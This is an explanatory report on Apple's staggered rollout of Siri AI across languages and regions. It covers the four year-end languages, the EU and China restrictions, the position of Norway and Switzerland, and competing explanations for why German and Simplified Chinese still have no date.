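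By early December, Apple's newsroom had listed no EU launch of Siri AI, and neither Apple nor the Commission appears to have announced an agreement. Earlier disputes have had different outcomes. In February 2024, Apple cited security and said the DMA forced it to remove web apps from the iPhone's home screen in the EU, but it reversed the decision about two weeks later after talks with the Commission. Live Translation with AirPods reached the EU in December 2025, three months after its release elsewhere. iPhone Mirroring has been missing there since 2024, and Apple still gives no release date.

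## The four languages promised by the end of 2026

Apple has promised Siri AI in Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese before the end of 2026. All four appeared in the first test version of the 27.3 updates in early November. Apple gave developers a release candidate on 7 December, but as of 8 December it had not released the updates to the public.

Apple made the promise on 26 October, when it released the 27.2 updates. In the passage that Tsai quotes, Apple described "Chinese (Traditional), Norwegian, Turkish, and Vietnamese coming by the end of the year". It didn't name a day or an update, so a release on 31 December would keep the promise. A test version wouldn't be enough, at least by Apple's own usage, because Apple used the word "availability" in the same announcement both for these four languages and for the five it released to everyone that day.

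### The 27.3 test versions

Apple released the first 27.3 test version to developers on 3 November, eight days after making the promise. Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3扩展Siri AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on MacRumors, lists all four languages and gives a new total of ten.

Two more test versions followed in November. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) reported on 1 December that the public could install the third too. Someone in Oslo who doesn't mind unfinished software can therefore probably already try Siri AI in Norwegian.

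The languages are slightly less certain to be in the release candidate. The German site mobiFlip's *Apple stellt iOS 27.3 fertig* (2026) includes further Siri AI languages, though not German, among the changes. But it notes that Apple had not yet published a list of changes, so it may have relied on the earlier test versions.

In *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here*, Blake (2026) calls 14 December "a likely date rather than a confirmed one" for the public release. The estimate assumes that Apple will take a week to go from release candidate to public release, as it did with 27.2. The schedule looks similar so far to that of the five October languages, which took 40 days from first test version to release. A 14 December release would make it 41 days for these four. Even if Apple had to issue a second release candidate, it would have more than two weeks to spare before the end of the year.

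Apple could still remove the languages just before release. It put a redesigned Health app in early test versions of iOS 27.2, as Blake notes, then removed it before the release and brought it back in 27.3. The October languages, however, were in the first 27.2 test version and reached the public.

### What speakers would get on the first day

Speakers of the four languages may start with a more capable assistant than English speakers had in September. Sina reports that 27.3 lets Siri AI carry out more complex tasks in 15 of Apple's own apps. It can delete files nobody has opened for a long time, unsubscribe from a mailing list, schedule a text message or close duplicate tabs in Safari. Sina doesn't specify whether all these tasks work in all ten languages.

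The new languages will probably lack some other features. In the 27.2 updates, recall of past conversations, improved dictation and suggestions in Messages worked only in English, and there is no sign that Apple has extended them.

Blake reported that daily usage limits already covered Siri AI in October, so they should apply to these languages from the start. Apple excludes some places from the higher iCloud+ limits, but none where these languages are mainly spoken, so people there should be able to pay for more usage.

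### Where the languages would bring in new users

In June, Apple announced only two regional exclusions, the European Union and China, according to IT Brief Australia, so Siri AI should already work in English in Taiwan, Norway, Turkey and Vietnam. The new languages matter most to people there who don't want to switch their phones to English.

| Language | Place | Approximate population | Is Siri AI available on iPhones there? |
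|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | Taiwan | 23 million | Yes, as far as Apple's exclusions show |
| Traditional Chinese | Hong Kong | 7.5 million | Probably |
| Norwegian | Norway | 5.6 million | Yes, because Norway is outside the EU |
| Turkish | Turkey | 86 million | Yes, as far as Apple's exclusions show |
| Vietnamese | Vietnam | 100 million | Yes, as far as Apple's exclusions show |

The populations are only a rough guide to how many people could benefit, since Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. Norway is the smallest of these markets, but a larger share of its people can probably afford a recent iPhone. Many Norwegians also speak English well, so some may have already switched their phones to English.

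Hong Kong is the least certain case. Apple usually treats it as a separate region from mainland China, with its own App Store, so the exclusion of China probably doesn't apply there. It's less clear whether people in Hong Kong will be able to talk to Siri AI in Cantonese or will have to type. Apple's promise covers Traditional Chinese, which is a writing system used in both Taiwan and Hong Kong, and doesn't specify a spoken language. Most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin, while most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese, and Siri has long offered the two as separate options.

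Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and Apple's announcement doesn't distinguish between them. Siri AI will most likely write in Bokmål, which most Norwegians use.

The new languages will also help people who live elsewhere. More than a million people in the United States speak Vietnamese at home, and they can use Siri AI in Vietnamese as soon as Apple releases it. Germany has a large Turkish-speaking population, but the EU restriction keeps Siri AI off iPhones there. Turkish speakers in Germany could soon use Siri AI in Turkish on a Mac, although it would still not support German.

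### Norway and the European Economic Area

The EU restriction could appear to apply in Norway too, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single-market rules to three countries outside the EU. Digi.no's *Apples Siri blir KI-assistent* (2026), a news agency report, may also have given Norwegian readers that impression in June by stating that Siri AI would not be available in "Europe".

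Apple's exclusion is narrower and covers only the EU, which Apple defines in a footnote to its June statement as the 27 member states, listed by name. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the three EEA countries outside the EU, aren't on the list. An iPhone owner in Oslo can therefore use Siri AI, but one in Stockholm can't use it in any language.

This might not last. EU laws don't automatically apply in Norway, but the EU marked the Digital Markets Act as relevant to the EEA, so Norway could eventually adopt the same rules. If it did before Apple and the European Commission settled their dispute, Apple might have the same objections to offering Siri AI on iPhones in Norway. Apple hasn't said what it would do.

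### How Apple Intelligence grew to 16 languages

Apple Intelligence, the wider set of features, went through a similar expansion earlier. It started in US English in October 2024 and reached 16 languages about a year later.

| Languages added | Promised date | Release | Total languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (US) | October 2024 | Late October 2024, with iOS 18.1 | 1 |
| English for other countries, including Canada and the UK | December 2024 | December 2024, with iOS 18.2 | 1 |
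| French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese (Brazil), Simplified Chinese and Spanish, plus English for India and Singapore | April 2025 | 31 March 2025 in the US, with iOS 18.4 | 9 |
| Danish, Dutch, Norwegian, Portuguese (Portugal), Swedish, Traditional Chinese, Turkish and Vietnamese | End of 2025 | Early November 2025, with iOS 26.1 | 16 |

The last group has eight entries but added only seven languages to the total, because Apple Intelligence already supported Brazilian Portuguese. In *iOS 26.1 brings Apple Intelligence to these eight new languages*, Christoffel calls it one of the biggest expansions to date. The total hasn't changed since. Apple (2026) listed the same 16 languages in June, and Blake found the same 16 in October.

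Apple met all four dates. It promised the largest group of languages for April (Apple, 2025) and released them slightly early, on 31 March in the United States. Apple's Australian announcement is dated 1 April because of the time difference.

The promise in the final row is the closest precedent for the current one, because it had the same kind of deadline and included the same four languages. Apple delivered them about eight weeks before the end of the year.

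In September 2024, Apple had also given a much looser date for Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish, planning to add them at some point in 2025, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple Intelligence in Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish and other languages*. By the end of October 2024 it had named April for the first of these additions, but it didn't give the definite list of languages for that update until February 2025, the day developers could start testing it. Siri AI has followed a similar pattern. Apple promised the October languages a week before they appeared in a test version, and the four year-end languages eight days before they did.

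Apple seems to decide which languages an update will include only when most of the work is done. This makes its good record less impressive but the year-end promise easier to believe.

### Languages and new features

Apple's record on Siri itself is much worse. iOS 18.4 brought the eight languages on time in 2025, but without the new version of Siri that people had expected that spring. The Star's *Apple's AI suite expanded to new languages but new Siri still missing* reports that three weeks earlier, an Apple spokeswoman had postponed it to "next year". English speakers got it in September 2026.

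Adding a language to Siri AI involves different risks from delivering the new Siri, which Apple still had to rebuild in 2025. Siri AI already works in six languages, so adding Norwegian is more like the language expansions that Apple completed on time.

Adding a language to Siri AI is still harder than adding Norwegian to Apple Intelligence was, because a tool that summarizes emails doesn't have to understand speech or act in apps. The October release is the only time Apple has added languages to this kind of assistant, and it arrived on time, five days before the end of the month.

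Apple said nothing about how well Siri AI will work in the four languages, and the assistant is still in beta. Apple could keep its promise by releasing them on time, even if Siri AI often misheard Vietnamese.

### A different order from Apple Intelligence

Apple is adding languages to Siri AI faster than it did to Apple Intelligence, which took five months to go beyond English. Siri AI took six weeks. It would reach ten languages in exactly three months if Apple released 27.3 on 14 December. One likely reason is that Apple's models already supported all of these languages for other features.

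The order has changed as well.

| Languages | Apple Intelligence | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| English | October 2024 | September 2026 |
| French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | March 2025 | October 2026 |
| German, Italian, Simplified Chinese | March 2025 | No date |
| Norwegian, Traditional Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese | November 2025 | Promised by the end of 2026 |
| Danish, Dutch, Swedish | November 2025 | No date |

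The five October languages also came early for Apple Intelligence. But the four year-end languages are now ahead of German, Italian and Simplified Chinese in the Siri AI rollout, even though Apple Intelligence supported those three about seven months before it supported the four.

Apple has promised Siri AI in Norwegian, but not in Danish or Swedish. The obvious difference is that Apple can offer Siri AI on iPhones in Norway, but not in Denmark or Sweden. Technical difficulty is an unlikely reason, because the three languages are closely related and Apple added them all to Apple Intelligence in the same update. The number of speakers doesn't explain the choice either, because German has far more speakers than Norwegian.

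## German, Simplified Chinese and four other languages without a date

Apple Intelligence supports 16 languages. Siri AI works in six of them, and Apple has promised four more by the end of 2026. That leaves German, Italian, Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Simplified Chinese. As of early December, Apple had not said when Siri AI would support them, and their speakers can use it only by switching their device to a supported language.

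Apple's October announcement gave no date for Siri AI in any of these six languages. ifun.de, a German site about Apple products, pointed out the omission of German the next morning, and mobiFlip headlined its report *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026) ("German is not included"). Apple could still announce a date at short notice, because it announced the four year-end languages only eight days before developers could test them. But 27.3 is probably the last big update of 2026, so German is very unlikely to arrive this year.

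### German on a Mac in Germany

A MacBook user in Germany with an M1 chip and everything set to German can already use most of Apple Intelligence, as Ben (2026) found in *Apple Intelligence auf dem Mac*, a September overview for ifun.de.

| Feature on the Mac | Does it work with the Mac and Siri set to German? |
|---|---|
| Writing Tools, for proofreading, rewriting and summarizing | Yes |
| Summaries in Mail, Messages and Notes | Yes |
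| Image Playground and the new photo-editing tools | Yes |
| Live Translation in Messages and calls | Yes |
| Creating events, reminders and shortcuts from a description | Yes |
| ChatGPT extension | Yes |
| Suggestions in Mail, personalized replies in Messages | No, English only |
| Improved dictation | No, English only |
| Call Context, suggested names for files and folders | Unclear |
| Siri AI | No |

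The row is marked "unclear" because the sources disagree. Ben listed both features as English-only, but on its support page from early November, Apple labels only other features that way. Apple may have added languages in the meantime.

A Mac user whose language isn't supported has to switch both the Mac and Siri to a supported language to get Siri AI. Since October, the options have included French and Spanish, which might suit someone whose English is weak.

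She may not have to speak English to Siri AI, though. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI auf dem Mac*, tested the beta in August with everything set to English, then asked questions in German. Siri AI understood him whether he spoke or typed, and answered in German. Ben reported the same in September, after the public release.

This means speech recognition on the Mac isn't limited to the language chosen for Siri. A French speaker who keeps her phone in English may therefore be able to talk to it in French. But the evidence is thin. Both reports come from one site, and one reader commented that it didn't work. The published example is a question about the weather, which doesn't show whether Siri AI can find a German email or add an item to the right German list.

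When Nicolas switched Siri to English on his Mac, Siri on his iPhone changed to English too, because both used the same Apple account. Turning off Siri's iCloud syncing didn't prevent it. The woman in Munich can't use Siri AI on her iPhone in any language, so if she switched, she would still have the older Siri there but would have to give it commands in English.

Apple Intelligence works only when the device and Siri are set to the same language, and her iPhone would now have German menus and an English Siri. Unless Apple has changed this since August, she would probably also lose notification summaries and the other Apple Intelligence features on her phone until she changed one of the settings. Someone who mostly uses Siri on the phone is probably better off leaving the Mac in German.

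### German speakers in Switzerland

In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, the obstacle is language. About 62 percent of residents have German or Swiss German as a main language, 23 percent French and 8 percent Italian. French speakers have had Siri AI in their own language since October, but German and Italian speakers with the same phones have to switch them to English or French to use it.

If the iPhone behaves like the Mac that Nicolas tested, the Zurich owner could leave the menus in English and ask her questions in German. She also avoids the Munich problem, since all her recent devices can run Siri AI and share one language. However, many people in Zurich write standard German and speak Swiss German at home, and nobody has shown that Siri AI understands Swiss German.

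Apple also seems to check the country of a user's Apple account when it enforces the EU restriction, so a German who moved to Zurich but kept a German account might still not get Siri AI on an iPhone.

Swiss customers who read German coverage could easily conclude that they are excluded. *iOS 27 und Apple Intelligence auf Deutsch*, which MacTechNews published in the summer, describes the pages Apple had just put online for German-speaking countries. Apple warned on them that most of the new functions would initially be missing from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, and it did not present some of them at all.

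### The EU dispute as an explanation

Apple has given no reason for leaving German out. In a comment on ifun.de's October article, a reader called Scotty wrote that German will come only when the EU restriction ends, because all the languages so far are also spoken outside the EU. Another reader replied that German is also spoken outside the EU.

Both are right about the facts, but where most speakers live matters more. Most speakers of German, Italian, Dutch, Danish and Swedish live in the EU, where Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on the iPhone, its most important product. Most people who use Simplified Chinese live in mainland China, where Siri AI isn't available at all.

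The four year-end languages fit the same pattern. After the October release, ten Apple Intelligence languages still lacked Siri AI. For the year-end release, Apple chose Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese, the only four of the ten whose speakers mostly live where Siri AI can run on an iPhone. A random choice of four languages would have had a 1 in 210 chance of producing exactly that set. Companies don't choose languages at random, and it is easy to find a pattern after the fact, but iPhone availability probably influenced the choice.

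There is also a loose precedent from February 2025, when Apple announced that the update adding German and Italian to Apple Intelligence would bring it to iPhones and iPads in the EU for the first time. But French, Japanese and Korean came in the same update, so Apple may simply have had a large batch of languages ready.

If Apple simply ranked languages by how many customers could use them today, German should arguably have come before Norwegian, which Apple has promised. Roughly 5.5 million people in Switzerland speak German as a main language, about as many as live in Norway. German would also be useful on Macs in Germany and Austria, which together have more than 90 million people.

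French is a problem for the theory too. Although most French speakers live outside the EU, many of them in Africa, a large share of the French speakers who own recent iPhones must live in France, and Apple still released French.

Apple may be holding German back until it can launch on iPhones in Germany, perhaps because a release that skipped most German iPhones would annoy more people than it pleased. In that case, German would arrive with the EU launch or after it. Alternatively, Apple may have given German a lower priority while the dispute lasts, without tying its release to the iPhone launch in Germany. German could then arrive on Macs and Swiss iPhones in any update.

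In mobiFlip's *Apple* (2026), a forecast from 8 November, Oliver Schwuchow expects Siri AI to leave beta in March 2027 with iOS 27.5 and to reach the EU, including Germany, at the same time. He reasons that Apple Intelligence reached Germany in a spring update and that Apple was reportedly optimistic about the EU that week. He presents the forecast as a guess, and Apple has not confirmed any of it. He also thinks Apple could announce German before the end of 2026 for release in 2027, as it did with Apple Intelligence.

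### Technical readiness as a rival explanation

Apple may not have finished German support. When Apple Intelligence reached the EU in 2025, *Apple Intelligence Available in EU* (Tsai, 2025) quoted a commentator who argued that regulation didn't fully explain the timing, because Apple also seemed to need time to train its models on the languages spoken there. The same could be true of Siri AI.

Looking at what Apple already offers in each language is one way to test this. Phone call translation is a useful comparison because the software has to recognize and produce speech.

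| Language | Siri AI | Live Translation in calls | Voicemail summaries | Apple Intelligence on Vision Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | No date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italian | No date | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simplified Chinese | No date | Yes | No | Yes |
| Danish, Dutch, Swedish | No date | No | No | No |
| Traditional Chinese | Promised for 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese | Promised for 2026 | No | No | No |

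Apple supports German in all three of these features and Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese in none of them, so German should be ahead of those three if readiness decided the order. Danish, Dutch and Swedish look at least as ready as Norwegian.

The German test on the Mac suggests the same thing, since Siri AI could already hold a conversation in German, which it doesn't officially support. That doesn't mean German is ready for release, because Apple may still have to check that Siri AI pronounces German names properly, or that it picks the right app when someone phrases a request in an unexpected way. But Apple presumably has to do the same checks for Norwegian.

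Readiness may explain why Apple didn't release all 16 languages at once, but not why these six came last. Access to iPhone customers fits the order better, despite the Swiss exception, though this is an inference from Apple's choices.

### Mainland China

The exclusion in mainland China is broader than the one in the EU because it also covers Macs, the Vision Pro and the whole of Apple Intelligence. In June, Apple said that neither Siri AI nor Apple Intelligence would be available there at launch, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026).

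Apple's stated reason is that it is working through "regulatory requirements", which it doesn't name. The most relevant rules are almost certainly China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for what their services produce and must prevent content that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the government. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

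An assistant that writes answers to general questions falls under these rules. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. A separate law restricts the transfer of personal information abroad, which matters for Siri AI because it may send lines from a user's messages to a server.

Apple has responded by working with Chinese companies, mainly Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) also names the search company Baidu as a reported partner, but Baidu's role is less clear.

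Progress has been slow. heise online's *Apple Intelligence* described a "false start" in China in spring 2026. Chinese regulators cleared the service in mid-July. Pandey's (2026) *Apple clears biggest hurdle to bringing Apple Intelligence to China* treated the clearance as the end of the hardest part, while Li's (2026) *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* more cautiously called it a key milestone.

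Li's caution was justified, because three months later Apple Intelligence still hadn't launched. On 14 October, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported a further clearance, this time for Alibaba's models. Tim Cook said in Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had approval, according to the headline of China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (于, 2026). TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Apple planned to launch it in December with iOS 27.3. Apple had not released that update to the public by 8 December.

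Even if the launch goes ahead, it probably won't include Siri AI. On its November support page, written after the October clearance, Apple promises owners in mainland China "a core set of Apple Intelligence features" once the service is available, but Apple says new features will stay unavailable while it deals with the regulations. Engadget reported in June that Siri AI was among the features Apple had excluded. Someone in Shanghai might therefore get Writing Tools and notification summaries in December but keep the older Siri.

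Siri AI is also harder to adapt for China. Apple built its current models with Google, and the most powerful one runs in Google's data centers, but China blocks most of Google's services. Apple would probably have to use Alibaba's models on servers in China and make sure they could search personal data and act in apps as reliably as its own models. Approval for a tool that rewrites emails may not cover all of these functions.

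### Simplified Chinese outside the mainland

Apple could release Siri AI in Simplified Chinese without launching it in mainland China, as it did with Apple Intelligence. On 31 March 2025, it added Simplified Chinese and made the new languages available in "nearly all regions around the world" (Apple, 2025), but mainland China remained excluded.

Apple's conditions depend on where someone bought the device, where they are and which country their account belongs to.

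| Device bought in | User is in | Account region | Does Apple Intelligence work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Anywhere | Any | No |
| Elsewhere | Mainland China | Mainland China | No |
| Elsewhere | Mainland China | Elsewhere | Yes |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Any | Yes |

Someone in Singapore with a locally bought iPhone can therefore already use Apple Intelligence in Simplified Chinese, and Siri AI in English. A student who brought her iPhone from Shanghai to Singapore can use neither, even with a new account.

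Limited demand for Simplified Chinese outside mainland China may be one reason Apple hasn't hurried. Singapore has about six million people, roughly three-quarters of its residents are ethnically Chinese, and simplified characters are standard there. But schools and offices mainly use English, so many people already set their phones to English. Malaysia has around seven million ethnic Chinese, and North America and Australia also have large Chinese communities, but none of these is as obvious a home market as Taiwan and Hong Kong are for Traditional Chinese.

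Apple may also worry about phones brought into mainland China. Under its current conditions, Siri AI keeps working in Beijing on a phone bought in Singapore with a Singaporean account. If it supported Simplified Chinese, it could answer political questions there in that language using models that Chinese regulators haven't approved. The same could happen in English or, soon, in Traditional Chinese, so this is at most a partial explanation.

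Much of the technical work for Simplified Chinese should be finished once Traditional Chinese arrives. People in Taiwan and Singapore both speak Mandarin, although accents and some vocabulary differ, and software can convert most text between the two scripts. Until Apple adds Simplified Chinese, a Mandarin speaker in Singapore who reads traditional characters could set both the phone and Siri to Traditional Chinese.
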